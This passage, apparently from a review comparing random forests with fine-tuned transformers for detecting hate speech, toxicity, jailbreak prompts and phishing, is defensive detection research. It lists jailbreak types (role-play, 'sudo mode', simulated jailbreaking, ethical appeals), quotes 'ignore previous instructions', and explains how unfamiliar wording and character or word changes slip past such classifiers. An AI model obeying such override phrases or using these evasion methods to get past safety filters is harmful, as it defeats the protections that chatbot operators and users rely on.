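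Majhi and colleagues gave both transformers the same single set of LoRA settings (rank 8, a learning rate of 0.0002, three passes through the data) and acknowledge that searching for better settings, or full fine-tuning, might have raised their scores. They also describe how easily this kind of training fails. Either of two problems with DeBERTa, if missed, would have made the forest appear to win easily. With one common number format, DeBERTa's F1 fell to near zero. With the layer names that suit Gemma, the software attached no LoRA matrices to DeBERTa and trained only the classification head, without giving an error.

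On the other three tasks the transformers scored higher than the forest every time.

| Task | Training messages | Share harmful | Forest F1 | DeBERTa F1 | Gemma F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | 549,438 | about 50% | 0.850 | 0.889 | 0.915 |
| Toxicity | 1,511,358 | 8% | 0.528 | 0.598 | 0.600 |
| Personal data | 35,214 | 88% | 0.989 | 0.997 | 0.997 |

The result is clearest for hate speech, which has 235,475 test messages and classes of equal size. The forest misclassified 15.3% of the messages, DeBERTa 10.8% and Gemma 8.3%. LightGBM was again the best of the simpler models, but at 12.7% it was still well behind DeBERTa and Gemma. The forest's F1 was 3.9 points lower than DeBERTa's. This is close to the 3.5-point gap between the forest and RoBERTa in the 38-model comparison when each of those two models is given the form of text that suits it.

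The toxicity scores are much harder to compare, because the models sit at very different points on the trade-off between precision and recall. For every 100,000 comments, of which about 8,100 are toxic, the reported scores work out as follows:

| Model | Toxic comments caught | Harmless comments flagged | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 3,400 | 1,300 | 0.53 |
| SVM | 4,000 | 1,200 | 0.60 |
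| LightGBM | 4,000 | 7,400 | 0.41 |
| DeBERTa, LoRA | 7,600 | 9,600 | 0.60 |
| Gemma, LoRA | 7,500 | 9,400 | 0.60 |

The SVM and the two transformers have the same F1, but the transformers catch nearly twice as many toxic comments as the SVM and wrongly flag almost eight times as many harmless ones, so a moderation team would not regard them as interchangeable. If the thresholds were set to give equal false-positive rates, either kind of model might be better.

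LightGBM had a lower F1 for toxic comments, the measure used for the other models, than the forest. Majhi and colleagues report an F1 of 0.674 for LightGBM and call it the best result of any model that runs without a graphics processor, but according to a footnote this figure is a macro-F1, the average over both classes. LightGBM's accuracy of 88.5% and recall of 49.8% imply a precision of about 35%, and so an F1 of 0.41 for toxic comments. Averaging this with the F1 of 0.94 for harmless comments gives 0.674. LightGBM caught about as many toxic comments as the SVM but wrongly flagged six times as many harmless ones.

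### Half the errors, and what that is worth

A second jailbreak comparison, *Machine Learning for Detection and Analysis of Novel LLM Jailbreaks* (Hawkins, Pramar and colleagues, 2025), found a clearer gap using BERT, RoBERTa's predecessor, as its transformer. The researchers started with 1,483 jailbreaks and 13,735 ordinary prompts, and added reworded versions made by translating prompts into Spanish and back and then replacing some words with synonyms. They trained and tested each model 30 times, on a new random split each time, so their averages are more reliable than a single run. Their closest equivalent to a random forest is extra trees, a variant that chooses its cut-offs partly at random.

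| Input | Classifier | Accuracy | Jailbreaks missed | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TF-IDF | Logistic regression | 88.7% | 15.1% | 0.954 |
| TF-IDF | LightGBM | 94.7% | 6.6% | 0.987 |
| TF-IDF | Extra trees | 96.5% | 4.2% | 0.986 |
| Frozen BERT vectors | Extra trees | 82.6% | 26.7% | 0.904 |
| Frozen BERT vectors | Logistic regression | 83.8% | 18.9% | 0.912 |
| Text | Fine-tuned BERT | 98.4% | 1.7% | 0.997 |

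Fine-tuned BERT had an error rate of 1.6%, less than half the 3.5% of extra trees. The standard deviation across the 30 runs was 0.3 points for BERT and 0.6 for extra trees, so the 1.9-point gap is unlikely to be due to chance.

BERT's frozen vectors did worse than plain word weights with every classifier that Hawkins and colleagues tried on both. BERT's advantage in detecting jailbreaks here must therefore come from fine-tuning. A forest attached to BERT without fine-tuning is unlikely to match a fine-tuned transformer's accuracy, although vectors from larger language models can do much better, as the results for Iris Content Guard showed.

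The absolute scores may be unreliable because Hawkins and colleagues don't say whether they kept all the reworded versions of a prompt on the same side of the train-test split. If they didn't, many test prompts were paraphrases of training prompts. The logistic regression's weak result suggests this kind of leakage. It scored almost 8 points below extra trees, whereas in Majhi and colleagues' jailbreak data a logistic regression on 20,000 word columns had an F1 of 0.962, about the same as the forest's. Leaked paraphrases would give a large advantage to models that can memorise individual messages. BERT can memorise them too, so leakage would probably have raised both of the top scores, and its effect on the gap between them is hard to guess.

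Suppose that the error rates hold, and that a chatbot receives a million prompts, 1,000 of which are jailbreaks. Extra trees would miss 42 jailbreaks and BERT 17. For someone trying to stop a rare and serious harm, those 25 matter. Most of the difference in workload comes from the other 999,000 prompts. If a share p of the test prompts were jailbreaks, then

error rate = p × miss rate + (1 − p) × false-positive rate,

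and for any p up to one half this gives a false-positive rate of about 3% for extra trees and 1.5% for BERT. Extra trees would therefore flag about 30,000 harmless prompts and BERT about 15,000. At 30 seconds for each review, the difference comes to 125 hours of work per million prompts. Even BERT's flags would be right only about 6% of the time, so halving the errors saves a lot of labour without making automatic blocking safe.

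### Forests that use only hand-built features

Few published studies seem to have compared a forest on a few dozen named features with a fine-tuned RoBERTa on the same harmful messages. The closest is *Taming the Online Software Engineering Tongue*, in which Cheriyan, Savarimuthu and Cranefield (2026) studied comments that moderators removed from Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers. For each of six classification tasks, they trained two versions of BERT, five forests and five SVMs. The forests and SVMs used different combinations of three groups of features: TF-IDF weights, the output of a sentiment tool (whether a comment is positive or negative, and how strongly), and 36 markers of politeness such as thanks, apologies, hedges and commands.

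BERT was best at detecting explicitly offensive comments, with an F1 of 0.92. An SVM with all three groups of features was best at detecting mildly offensive ones, such as "You should do your homework yourself". BERT came first in three of the six tasks, with the SVM that used all the features close behind, and an SVM came first in the other three. The forests as a group scored significantly lower than the SVMs.

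The forests and SVMs that used politeness markers scored higher than those that didn't, while sentiment made no significant difference. Only one forest and one SVM per task used politeness markers alone. Cheriyan and colleagues found no significant difference between models with and without TF-IDF weights, but that comparison has only 12 results in one group and pools six tasks, so it could easily miss a real difference.

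The set-up also favoured the simpler models. Cheriyan and colleagues tuned the settings of the forests and SVMs but trained BERT with the settings its developers recommended. They could also choose from five versions of the SVM but only two of BERT. If BERT had received equal treatment, the SVM's advantage might have been smaller.

*StyloMetrix* (2023) describes a tool that computes features of grammar and word choice, and its results suggest that these hand-built features measure something a transformer doesn't fully pick up. Appending them to RoBERTa's vectors changed its scores by between −1 and +4 points on two English hate-speech collections. On Polish cyberbullying, the gain over a fine-tuned RoBERTa was one point, from 0.93 to 0.94.

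### Two neighbouring tasks

Tests of purely hand-built features are easier to find in research on detecting AI-written text. Such features suit that task unusually well because it involves identifying a style of writing.

In *Detecting the Machine*, Baidya, Baidya and Chawla (2026) tested classifiers on HC3, a collection of human and ChatGPT answers to the same questions. They matched the lengths of the human and ChatGPT answers so that classifiers could not tell them apart by word count. A forest using 22 features, including sentence length, variety of vocabulary, punctuation and the frequency of hedging words, had an AUC of 0.977, which is strong for so few features. RoBERTa had an AUC of 0.999. Given one human answer and one AI answer, the forest rated the human answer as more likely to be AI-written in about one of 43 pairs, and RoBERTa did so in about one of 1,700.

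Baidya and colleagues then extended the list to more than 60 features. The forest's accuracy reached 97.9% and XGBoost's 99.3%, compared with 96.8% for RoBERTa. However, RoBERTa's AUC was as high as XGBoost's, after only one pass through the training data. Almost all its errors at the fixed threshold of 0.5 were human answers with scores close to 1. Nearly all the AI answers scored higher still, so a threshold much closer to 1 would have removed many of these errors. The longer list also includes perplexity, a measure of how poorly a language model predicts each sentence. Baidya and colleagues call the XGBoost version "fully interpretable", but several of its most useful features come from GPT-2 Small, a transformer with 117 million weights, nearly as many as RoBERTa-base's 125 million.

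For a 2025 contest, Ochab, Matias and colleagues (2025, *StylOch at PAN*) trained a LightGBM classifier on more than 500,000 texts, using several thousand linguistic features, mostly the frequencies of word and grammar patterns. It averaged 0.921 over five measures on the main test, below both the organisers' TF-IDF baseline (0.940) and the winning entry (0.991). Part of this test involved AI models absent from the training data, so it was harder than a purely in-distribution test. They had also tried the 195 predefined features of StyloMetrix, which are easier to interpret, but these scored consistently lower than the thousands of automatically generated ones.

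Some claims that simple classifiers match transformers are made without testing both on the same data. *A Lightweight Approach to Detection of AI-Generated Texts Using Stylometric Features* (Aityan, Claster and colleagues, 2025) reports about 95% accuracy for a random forest using 68 features and describes this as competitive with transformers, but the transformer results come from other papers that used different data. The paper also describes the forest's input elsewhere as a TF-IDF matrix, which leaves some doubt about whether it was trained on those 68 features.

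Phishing emails are closer to harmful text, since the sender wants something from the reader and the wording often reveals it. Ahmed and Pourmoafi (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness of Phishing Email Detection*, pooled 82,255 emails from six public collections. On ordinary test emails, a logistic regression on TF-IDF weights classified 98.6% correctly and DistilBERT 99.0%. Neither model is a forest, but the 0.4-point gap shows how little a transformer can add when word weights are already this accurate. *Nebulon Enterprise Simulated Threats for Phishing Research (NEST-Phish)* (2026) compared forests trained on yes-or-no features of an email's structure, on TF-IDF weights, and on both. The combination was best, but only slightly better than the text alone. The emails were synthetic, and real ones may have more informative structure.

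### When the two come out level

These results suggest several conditions under which a simple classifier might match a transformer. The most obvious is that particular words mark the harm, so a model that ignores context loses little accuracy. Majhi and colleagues checked this on each of their tasks by training a logistic regression on only the K words or word pairs most strongly associated with the labels, and measuring its F1 as they increased K.

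| Task | F1 if everything is flagged | F1 with 100 columns | F1 with 20,000 columns | Gemma's lead over the forest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal data | 0.938 | 0.988 | 0.989 | 0.008 |
| Jailbreaks | 0.697 | 0.896 | 0.962 | 0.014 |
| Hate speech | 0.660 | 0.723 | 0.820 | 0.065 |
| Toxicity | 0.150 | 0.508 | 0.510 | 0.072 |

The transformer's lead is smaller on tasks where a classifier using only a hundred words and phrases does better. Four tasks are a small sample, and the thresholds make the toxicity row harder to interpret, but the contrast between jailbreaks and hate speech is large. Jailbreaks tend to reuse stock phrases about ignoring instructions or playing an unrestricted character. On hate speech, the hundred-phrase classifier hardly improves on flagging every message.

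Simple classifiers can still trail transformers when harmful text has a telltale vocabulary. *ToxiSpanSE* (2023) tested methods for marking the toxic words within comments on computer code, a task that should favour a word list. The list scored an F1 of 0.69 and RoBERTa 0.88. On Stack Overflow, BERT did better on the explicit comments, which are full of swearing, and the SVM did better on the mild ones, which mostly lack it. That is the opposite of what we would expect if simple classifiers needed a telltale vocabulary to match transformers. Politeness markers may explain the result. The evidence better fits the condition that the features measure whatever makes a message harmful under the policy, which may be its vocabulary or its tone. Neither a list of insults nor a count of apologies would help detect "go back where you came from".

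The way researchers collect data can make individual words look more useful for classification than they are. Because hate speech is rare, researchers often find examples by searching for slurs. If they then take the harmless examples from random posts, the search terms alone separate the classes, and a forest needs only a few splits to find them. If both classes come from the same keyword search, every message contains the terms, and a classifier needs the context to distinguish a slur used as an insult from one that someone quotes or reclaims. A forest is therefore more likely to match a transformer on data collected the first way than the second, though none of the experiments above tests this prediction. Majhi and colleagues' jailbreak data has a related weakness. Four of its nine collections contributed no harmless prompts to the test on unfamiliar sources and probably contain none,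 so any phrase typical of one of them becomes a reliable sign of a jailbreak in the mixed test.

Another common argument for simple models is that they suit small training sets. Cheriyan and colleagues had fewer than 10,000 comments for the mild-offence task and suggest this as one reason BERT did worse. Majhi and colleagues' results also fit, as the gap between the two kinds of model was small with about 28,000 training prompts and large with 549,000 messages. But the tasks differ in many other ways, so the size of the training set may have had no effect. BERT did clearly better in Hawkins and colleagues' test, which began with fewer than 1,500 jailbreaks. In principle, a transformer could even need fewer labels, since it has already learned in pretraining which words have similar meanings, while a forest on TF-IDF weights has to learn about each word separately. A tester can check the effect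 of training set size for a given policy by training both models on 500, 1,000, 2,000 and more messages from the same set and seeing whether, and at what size, one overtakes the other.

Wrong labels in the test set make the measured differences between models smaller than the true ones. If a share e of the labels is wrong at random and a model's true error rate is r, its measured error rate is r(1 − e) + (1 − r)e, or e + r(1 − 2e). With 10% of labels wrong, models with true error rates of 8% and 4% have measured error rates of 16.4% and 13.2%. The second model appears to make only about a fifth fewer mistakes than the first, when it actually makes half as many.

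The same formula limits how much label noise can affect the results, because no model that does better than chance can have a measured error rate below e. Gemma got 2.7% of the jailbreak prompts wrong, so at most 2.7% of those labels can be random errors. Errors at that rate would narrow the gaps between models by only about 5%, so the near-tie between the forest and DeBERTa must have another cause. Noise could matter a lot only in the toxicity task. If annotators mistakenly marked 3% of harmless comments as toxic, those would make up about a third of all the comments labelled toxic.

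Majhi and colleagues partly blame the labels for the low scores on toxicity. They call an F1 of 0.51 a "hard ceiling" because the logistic regression stayed at that score however many columns it had. But the SVM and both transformers reached 0.60 on this task, so the limit is specific to that regression. The regression also seems to have been trained on only 4,087 toxic comments, about 3% of those available.

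The remaining condition is a test so easy that every model scores near the top. On personal data, ten columns were enough for an F1 of 0.988. The forest scored 0.989 and Gemma 0.997, but the forest got about 285 of the 15,094 test messages wrong and Gemma only about 68. On phishing, DistilBERT was half a percentage point more accurate than the logistic regression, which meant about a third fewer errors. Error counts are more informative than scores on tests like these. It also helps to run the hundred-column regression first, because it trains quickly. If it comes close to the best model, the test is probably too easy to show whether a transformer would be worth having on harder messages.

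## Accuracy when the messages change

The wording of harmful messages changes as new topics, insults and evasion tricks appear, so a classifier soon has to score messages unlike its training data. Random forests and fine-tuned transformers both lose accuracy on such messages, and a forest on TF-IDF weights can lose nearly all of it. In a test by Majhi and colleagues, the forest caught 94% of harmful prompts from familiar sources and 6% from new ones. Gemma caught 97% from familiar sources and 67% from new ones, but it also raised many more false alarms on the new sources. Tree models appear to handle distorted spelling far better than transformers, but probably only because the training data differed.

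### Holding out sources, attack types and periods

The usual way to test a classifier on unfamiliar messages is to leave one collection out of training and test on it, which can be repeated for each collection in turn. *When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) did this with 18 collections containing 105,000 prompts, just under half of them malicious. The classifier was a logistic regression on frozen vectors from Llama-3.1-8B, a language model with 8 billion weights. Its AUC was 0.996 when the training and test prompts came from the same collections, and 0.912 when the test collection was left out of training. With three other language models, the AUC fell by between 0.08 and 0.165.

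The drop in accuracy varied a lot between collections, from 94.5% to 69.1% on one but only from 97.9% to 96.7% on another, so a test with one held-out source is weak evidence. Part of the drop may come from source recognition, since eleven of the collections contain only malicious or only harmless prompts. But accuracy also fell by an average of 12.5 points across five collections with a fair mixture of both, so source recognition can't explain all of it.

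Leaving out one collection is too easy a test if a similar one stays in the training set. AdvBench and HarmBench, for example, both consist of plainly harmful requests. Fomin's classifier caught 71% of these requests when its training data included the other collection, but only 45% when it included neither. For the same reason, a tester who wants to know how a classifier handles a new type of attack should hold out every example of that type, whichever collection it comes from.

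To test on later periods, the tester sorts the messages by date, trains the classifier on those before a cut-off and tests it on each following month separately. The results show how quickly accuracy declines, and so how often the classifier needs retraining. Before testing, the tester has to remove reposts of old messages from the later months. The same annotators should label both periods under the same policy, because otherwise a change in labelling can look like a change in language.

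Whatever testers hold out, they should set the threshold using familiar messages, because in real use nobody has labels for the new ones yet. The test set also needs plenty of harmless messages from the new source. Without them, a classifier that flags anything unfamiliar looks as good as one that recognises new kinds of harm.

### Jailbreaks from five new sources

Majhi and colleagues trained on four of their nine collections and tested on the other five, which supplied 3,196 harmful prompts but only 100 harmless ones. Some counts of harmless prompts below are calculated from rounded scores.

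| Model | Harmful prompts caught | Harmless prompts flagged (of 100) | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 6% | 0 | 0.114 |
| LightGBM | 26% | 3 | 0.412 |
| SVM (words) | 27% | 7 | 0.424 |
| DeBERTa, LoRA | 48% | about 19 | 0.645 |
| Gemma, LoRA | 67% | about 22 | 0.795 |
| Mamba | 98% | 42 | 0.981 |
| Flag everything | 100% | 100 | 0.985 |

The last row shows why F1 is misleading here. Since 97% of the test prompts are harmful, a program that flags every prompt has 97% precision and 100% recall. PromptGuard-86M, a ready-made detector from Meta, in effect did this. It flagged all 100 harmless prompts, yet had a slightly higher F1 than Mamba. Mamba flagged 42 of the harmless prompts, and at that rate a chatbot using it would block about 42% of ordinary prompts. Reporting recall and the false-positive rate separately avoids the problem.

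The false alarms also complicate the comparison between the simple models and the transformers. DeBERTa caught 21 points more of the harmful prompts than the SVM did, but flagged nearly three times as many harmless ones. If each model's scores for harmful and for harmless prompts followed bell curves of equal width, raising DeBERTa's threshold until it flagged only 7 harmless prompts would cut its recall to about 26%, no better than the SVM's. The same calculation puts LightGBM roughly level with Gemma. These estimates are rough because, with only 100 harmless prompts, a count of 7 could reflect a true false-positive rate anywhere from about 3% to 14%. Still, the results don't establish that transformers are much better at ranking new harmful prompts above new harmless ones. At thresholds fixed in advance, which a moderation team would have to use, the simple models missed most of the new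 attacks.

The forest's 6% is probably also due in part to a threshold that was too high. It flagged no harmless prompts, so a lower threshold would have caught more attacks, perhaps with few false positives.

### Whether the new sources were really new

Mamba caught nearly all the attacks despite being smaller than DeBERTa, but it had almost certainly trained on the five collections that this test was supposed to hold out. Majhi and colleagues don't list which collections its jailbreak training used, but they used a single trained version of Mamba for every test, including the one on a mixture of all nine collections.

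Other scores in the same paper show how much that matters. Majhi and colleagues also took models trained on the random mixture and tested them on the same five collections. The mixture put about 70% of all prompts in the training set, so these models' training data probably included most of the test prompts.

| Model | F1, five sources held out of training | F1, all nine sources in the training mixture |
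|---|---|---|
| LightGBM | 0.41 | 0.99 |
| DeBERTa, LoRA | 0.65 | 0.97 |
| Gemma, LoRA | 0.80 | 1.00 |

The LightGBM figure in the right-hand column comes from a separate experiment on combining models, where LightGBM's training data is clear only from context. Mamba's 0.98 belongs in the same column and is weak evidence of how Mamba would handle unfamiliar attacks.

The held-out test changed the kind of harm as well as the wording. Fomin classifies AdvBench and HarmBench, two of the five held-out collections, as harmful requests instead of jailbreaks, because they mostly ask for something harmful outright. A classifier trained on the stock phrases of jailbreaks is unlikely to flag a request without them. Some of the fall in recall therefore comes from a mismatch between the training labels and what the test counted as harmful. A team whose policy covers both kinds of prompt could avoid this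 mismatch by training on both.

### Why the errors are confident

Words that don't appear in the training messages have no effect on a TF-IDF model's score, so an unfamiliar attack can leave the score at its starting value. Suppose a logistic regression starts every message at −2 and adds 3 for the phrase "ignore previous instructions". A prompt with that phrase gets a total of 1, which the logistic function converts to a score of 0.73. A plainly worded request for help with a crime doesn't contain the phrase, so it stays at −2 and scores 0.12, the same as an ordinary question about cooking.

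A forest does much the same. At each node that checks for a known phrase, the message takes the branch for messages without it, so it ends up grouped with mostly harmless training messages. In both models, a lack of evidence produces a low score, though a score near 0.5 would better signal that the message is unfamiliar. Adding columns doesn't necessarily help. When Majhi and colleagues trained a logistic regression on the four collections, its F1 on the other five was 0.39 with 500 columns and 0.30 with 20,000, probably because the extra columns recorded more vocabulary specific to the training sources.

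At most 60% of the new attacks received a confident verdict of harmless, judging by the counts in Majhi and colleagues' paper, which reports 72%. LightGBM, helped by a short list of suspicious patterns, missed 2,307 of the 3,196 harmful prompts (72%), but some of these were near misses. When Mamba rechecked the prompts that scored between 0.35 and 0.65, it caught 397 of the 2,307, so no more than 1,910 can have scored below 0.35. This is still a serious problem for any design that passes only uncertain cases to a larger model or a person.

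Such errors are failures of calibration, the agreement between a classifier's scores and how often it is right. To check calibration, a tester groups messages by score and compares each group's average score with the share of its messages that are harmful. Among messages that score about 0.2, about a fifth should be harmful. Majhi and colleagues calibrated their SVMs, but a correction learned from familiar sources can't account for attacks that the model scores as harmless.

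The share of harmful messages in the test set also affects calibration. About half the prompts in this experiment's training set were harmful, but the test set had 32 harmful prompts for every harmless one. If a classifier were perfectly calibrated on an even mixture, a score of 0.2 would mean the odds of harm were 1 to 4 in that mixture. In the test set the odds would be 32 to 4, so 89% of the prompts with that score would be harmful even if nobody had changed the wording. A calibration check on unfamiliar messages should therefore use the proportion of harmful messages expected in practice. The 60% figure isn't affected by this proportion because it counts only harmful prompts.

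As a safeguard, a system using a TF-IDF model can send a message for review, whatever its score, when a high share of its words never appeared in the training data. This check takes little compute, and Majhi and colleagues suggest a signal of this kind for distorted text. The check won't catch attacks written in ordinary words, such as a harmful request phrased like a homework question.

### Held-out attack types

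Hawkins and colleagues held out attack types instead of sources and got much better results. They trained BERT on every type of jailbreak except one, tested it on the omitted type, and did this for each of five types.

| Held-out type | Share caught |
|---|---|
| Asking the chatbot to play a character | 96% |
| Asking it to act as a superior model | 100% |
| Claiming administrator access ("sudo mode") | 100% |
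| Asking it to simulate being jailbroken | 96% |
| Giving ethical reasons to break the rules | 92% |

Three of the five types (the superior model, sudo mode and simulated jailbreaking) belong to one family, so similar types stayed in the training set when one was removed. Hawkins and colleagues attribute the near-perfect results on that family to this. Ethical appeals have the least in common with the other types, and BERT missed the most of them.

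The test was probably easier than it looks. People labelled only a small part of the jailbreaks by type, including ten ethical appeals. BERT classifiers with an accuracy of just over 80% labelled the rest, so some prompts of the held-out type must have stayed in the training data under the wrong label. About 95% of the original jailbreaks also came from a single collection, so BERT could learn that collection's general style from the remaining types. Hawkins and colleagues didn't run the test on extra trees or LightGBM, so it can't show whether simple models generalise worse across attack types.

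### Hate speech from other places and other writers

Research on hate speech also finds large losses on new collections. The review *Towards generalisable hate speech detection* (2021) describes two earlier models that lost more than 30 points of macro F1 when researchers moved them from one Twitter collection to another. In a different experiment with four collections, BERT lost between 2 and 30 points. *How Hate Speech Varies by Target Identity* (2022) cites a 2020 study in which models based on BERT generalised better than others. These results are old, but they are consistent with the jailbreak test, where pretraining reduced the losses without eliminating them.

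Training on more varied sources also helps. Antypas and Camacho-Collados (2023), in *Robust Hate Speech Detection in Social Media*, fine-tuned language models on different collections and found that combining collections made the models more robust, even when the combined training set was no larger than a single collection. Someone with a fixed labelling budget would therefore do better to spread it over several sources.

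A detector's accuracy can also depend on which language model wrote the message. *HATEBENCH* (Shen, Wu and colleagues, 2025) tested eight existing detectors on 7,838 messages that six language models had written about 34 identity groups and three people had labelled. The detectors included several fine-tuned BERT and RoBERTa models but no simple classifiers. Perspective, Google's toxicity-scoring service, had a macro F1 of 0.878 on text from GPT-3.5 and 0.621 on text from the newer GPT-4. The macro F1 of TweetHate, a RoBERTa model, fell only from 0.840 to 0.824.

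False alarms account for much of Perspective's drop. Its accuracy on harmless messages fell from 82% to 46%, while the share of those messages containing swearing rose from 17% with GPT-3.5 to 53% with GPT-4. Detectors often flagged emphatic praise of a group, which people had labelled harmless. Dhara and Sheth's RoBERTa also wrongly flagged some strongly worded reader comments.

AI-written text wasn't harder to classify in general, since every detector did worse on a collection of human-written posts than on the AI-written messages overall. Both language models are now old, so the exact scores matter less than the finding that changing the generator can lower one detector's score by 26 points and another's by 2.

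### Distorted spelling

People trying to get past a filter may swap or drop letters, replace them with similar-looking symbols, or insert invisible characters. The altered word no longer matches its TF-IDF column, though columns for short runs of characters can still match the unchanged parts. A transformer's tokenizer splits the altered word into fragments that rarely appeared in the model's pretraining data.

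Majhi and colleagues applied random distortions of these kinds to the jailbreaks and the harmless prompts in their mixed test set. The percentages below are calculated from their precision and recall.

| Model | Jailbreaks caught | Harmless prompts flagged | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 95% | 8% | 0.939 |
| LightGBM | 94% | 5% | 0.948 |
| DeBERTa, LoRA | 86% | 76% | 0.684 |
| Gemma, LoRA | 56% | 7% | 0.687 |
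| Flag everything | 100% | 100% | 0.697 |

DeBERTa and Gemma have almost the same F1 but make different errors. DeBERTa flagged most of the distorted prompts, harmless or not. Gemma missed nearly half the jailbreaks but rarely flagged a harmless prompt. Few people distort harmless messages on purpose, so DeBERTa's false alarms would be less common in real use than in this test.

The tree models that Majhi and colleagues tested on distorted text had almost certainly trained on distorted text too. Majhi and colleagues say the models learned from ordinary text, and conclude from the test that the simple classifiers are more robust. But the paper lists a distorted training set of 27,641 prompts as the training data for the SVMs in this test, and reports a separate LightGBM threshold for distorted text. The strongest evidence comes from the experiments on combining models, where a LightGBM that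 scores 0.97 on ordinary prompts has an F1 of only about 0.35 on the same distorted prompts. LightGBM couldn't also score 0.948 on them in this test unless the training data differed.

The LoRA models were apparently trained on ordinary text only, as the stated procedure requires. If so, LightGBM's 26-point lead over Gemma is the lead of a model trained on distorted text over one that wasn't. When both are trained on ordinary text, Gemma leads instead, by 0.69 to 0.35.

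A tree model can handle distorted spelling if its training set contains similar distortions. LightGBM then does almost as well as on ordinary text. Fine-tuned transformers would probably benefit too, because Mamba, whose training included distorted prompts, reached 0.927. A tester could check this by training each model with and without distorted copies of the training messages, and including in the test some kinds of distortion absent from both training sets.

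### Deliberate rewording

Random distortion is milder than an attack by someone who keeps editing a message until it gets past the classifier. *Adversarially Robust Detection of Harmful Online Content* (Chai, Liu and colleagues, 2025) lists earlier experiments with such attacks. In one, character changes cut a random forest's F1 on hate speech from 75% to 56%, and in another they cut ALBERT's accuracy from 91.8% to 13.1%. The experiments used different data and attacks, so they don't show that random forests are more robust.

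Furniturewala and Zubiaga (2025), in *Towards Inclusive Toxic Content Moderation*, attacked four toxicity classifiers based on BERT and RoBERTa by changing words in the messages. They report that accuracy fell from around 80% to almost zero, but the second figure seems to cover only altered messages that had already fooled the model. The attack succeeded on 33% to 69% of the messages it was tried on. It finds the most damaging word changes using gradients, which are computed from the model's weights and measure how a small change in the input would alter the score. A forest doesn't have gradients, so a fair comparison needs an attack that uses only each model's scores.

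To counter disguised messages, Chai and colleagues propose asking a language model to reword each message several times, then averaging the classifier's scores over all the versions, including the original. If a disguised insult scores 0.2 and four rewordings score 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9, the average is 0.64 and a threshold of 0.5 catches it. This works only if the rewordings recover the disguised meaning and don't soften it. Their full system also averages over several classifiers, giving more weight to predictions it estimates to be reliable, and they found that it improved accuracy under attack in detecting hate speech, rumours and extremist content. The method could protect a forest as well as a transformer, but running a language model on every message would remove most of the forest's compute advantage.

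### Minimal pairs

Small sets of hand-written messages can show which kinds of language a classifier misclassifies. In a minimal pair, a small change of wording or context changes the correct label.

| What the pair tests | Harmful | Harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Negation | "Immigrants are vermin" | "Immigrants are not vermin" |
| Quotation | "Go back where you came from" | "A man told my mum to go back where she came from" |
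| Reclaimed words | A slur aimed at a stranger | The same slur, used with pride by a member of the group |

HateCheck, a public test suite for hate speech, contains short messages for each of these cases and many others, including altered spellings. A tester can add pairs to test the rules of a particular policy.

Some TF-IDF models cannot classify both messages in the negation pair correctly, because standard lists of common words include "not" and removing those words makes the messages identical. Keeping the common words and adding columns for word pairs makes the messages distinguishable, but only helps if "not vermin" occurred in the training data. In the quotation pair, both messages contain "go back" and "came from", and the evidence that someone is reporting abuse is spread over the rest of the sentence. A transformer is more likely to classify this pair correctly, though the false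 alarms on emphatic praise are a reason to test it too.

The best measure is the share of pairs in which the classifier labels both messages correctly. A program that flags everything labels half the messages correctly but gets no pair fully right. If the harmful message in a pair scores higher but both fall on the same side of the threshold, the model has detected the difference, and a new threshold or more training examples may fix the error.

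### Dialects and groups

A classifier can be accurate on average and still wrongly flag one group's messages far more often than another's. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) summarises the main evidence on African American English. Sap and colleagues (2019) found that models trained on widely used hate-speech collections were up to twice as likely to label tweets in this dialect offensive. Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019) trained classifiers on five Twitter collections and found bias against the dialect in every classifier.

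The labels are part of the cause. Annotators were significantly less likely to call a tweet offensive after Sap and colleagues told them the author's likely dialect. A forest and a transformer trained on the same biased labels can both learn to associate the dialect with offensiveness, the forest through columns for words common in the dialect and the transformer through its weights. An interpretable model doesn't remove this bias, but may make it easier to find.

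*How AI Fails* (Ghimire, 2025) tested a BERT toxicity model on 10,000 tweets in African American English and 10,000 in Standard American English. The average toxicity score was 0.28 for the African American English tweets and 0.15 for the others, and the model flagged more of the African American English tweets at every threshold between the extremes. Ghimire assumed that all the tweets were harmless, and another model had assigned the dialects, so some of the gap may come from real differences in content. Ghimire avoids that problem in a teaching tool by using pairs such as "She is at the library studying" and "She at the library studying", which have the same meaning and are both clearly harmless.

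Hand-built features might reduce this error, because both library sentences contain the same number of insults and the same share of capitals. But the bias would return if the list of insults included words the dialect uses in a friendly way, or if a feature counted nonstandard spellings.

Errors also vary with the group a message is about. In tests by Shen and colleagues, Perspective's F1 on AI-written messages ranged from 0.667 for messages about gay people to 0.933 for messages about Christians. The groups ranked differently on human-written posts, so differences found on one kind of text can't be assumed to hold for another.

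To compare groups properly, a tester uses messages that people have labelled under the policy, applies the same threshold to every group, and computes each group's false-positive rate and recall. The samples need to be large. Suppose a classifier wrongly flags 6% of one group's harmless messages and 3% of another's. With 200 harmless messages from each group, the 95% interval for the difference is 3 ± 4 points, which is inconclusive. With 1,000 from each, it is 3 ± 1.8 points, which is enough to show that the false-positive rates differ.

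## Measuring training time, storage and running cost

A linear classifier on TF-IDF weights usually takes far less computing to train and run than a fine-tuned transformer. The saving from a random forest is less certain. In jailbreak tests by Majhi and colleagues, the forest took 67 milliseconds (ms) to score a message on ordinary processors (CPUs), while DeBERTa took 27 ms on a graphics processor (GPU). By their pricing method, the forest still costs about half as much per message, because machines without a GPU are cheaper to rent. A claim that a model is "lightweight" therefore needs a unit, such as seconds, megabytes, dollars or watt-hours.

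### Time, and what counts as part of it

Training time is the time it takes to produce a finished classifier from the labelled messages. It needs two figures, one for a single run with the final settings and one for the whole search used to choose those settings.

Training time and running time should both include feature extraction, the step that turns text into the classifier's input. For example, timing only the forest that Aityan and colleagues built to detect AI-written text would leave out most of the computation. The forest takes up only 10.6 MB, but each text first goes through spaCy, a language-processing library whose own trained model labels parts of speech and works out the grammar of every sentence.

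Running speed also needs two figures. Latency is how long one message waits for its score, and throughput is how many messages the system scores per second. *The Efficiency Misnomer* (Dehghani, Arnab and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a model that processes a batch of 100 items in one second. Its throughput is 100 items per second, but its latency is one second. A live chat filter needs low latency, and *Efficient Toxicity Detection in Gaming Chats* (Tereshchenko and Hämäläinen) gives a typical limit of 100 ms. For rescoring an archive of old posts, only throughput matters.

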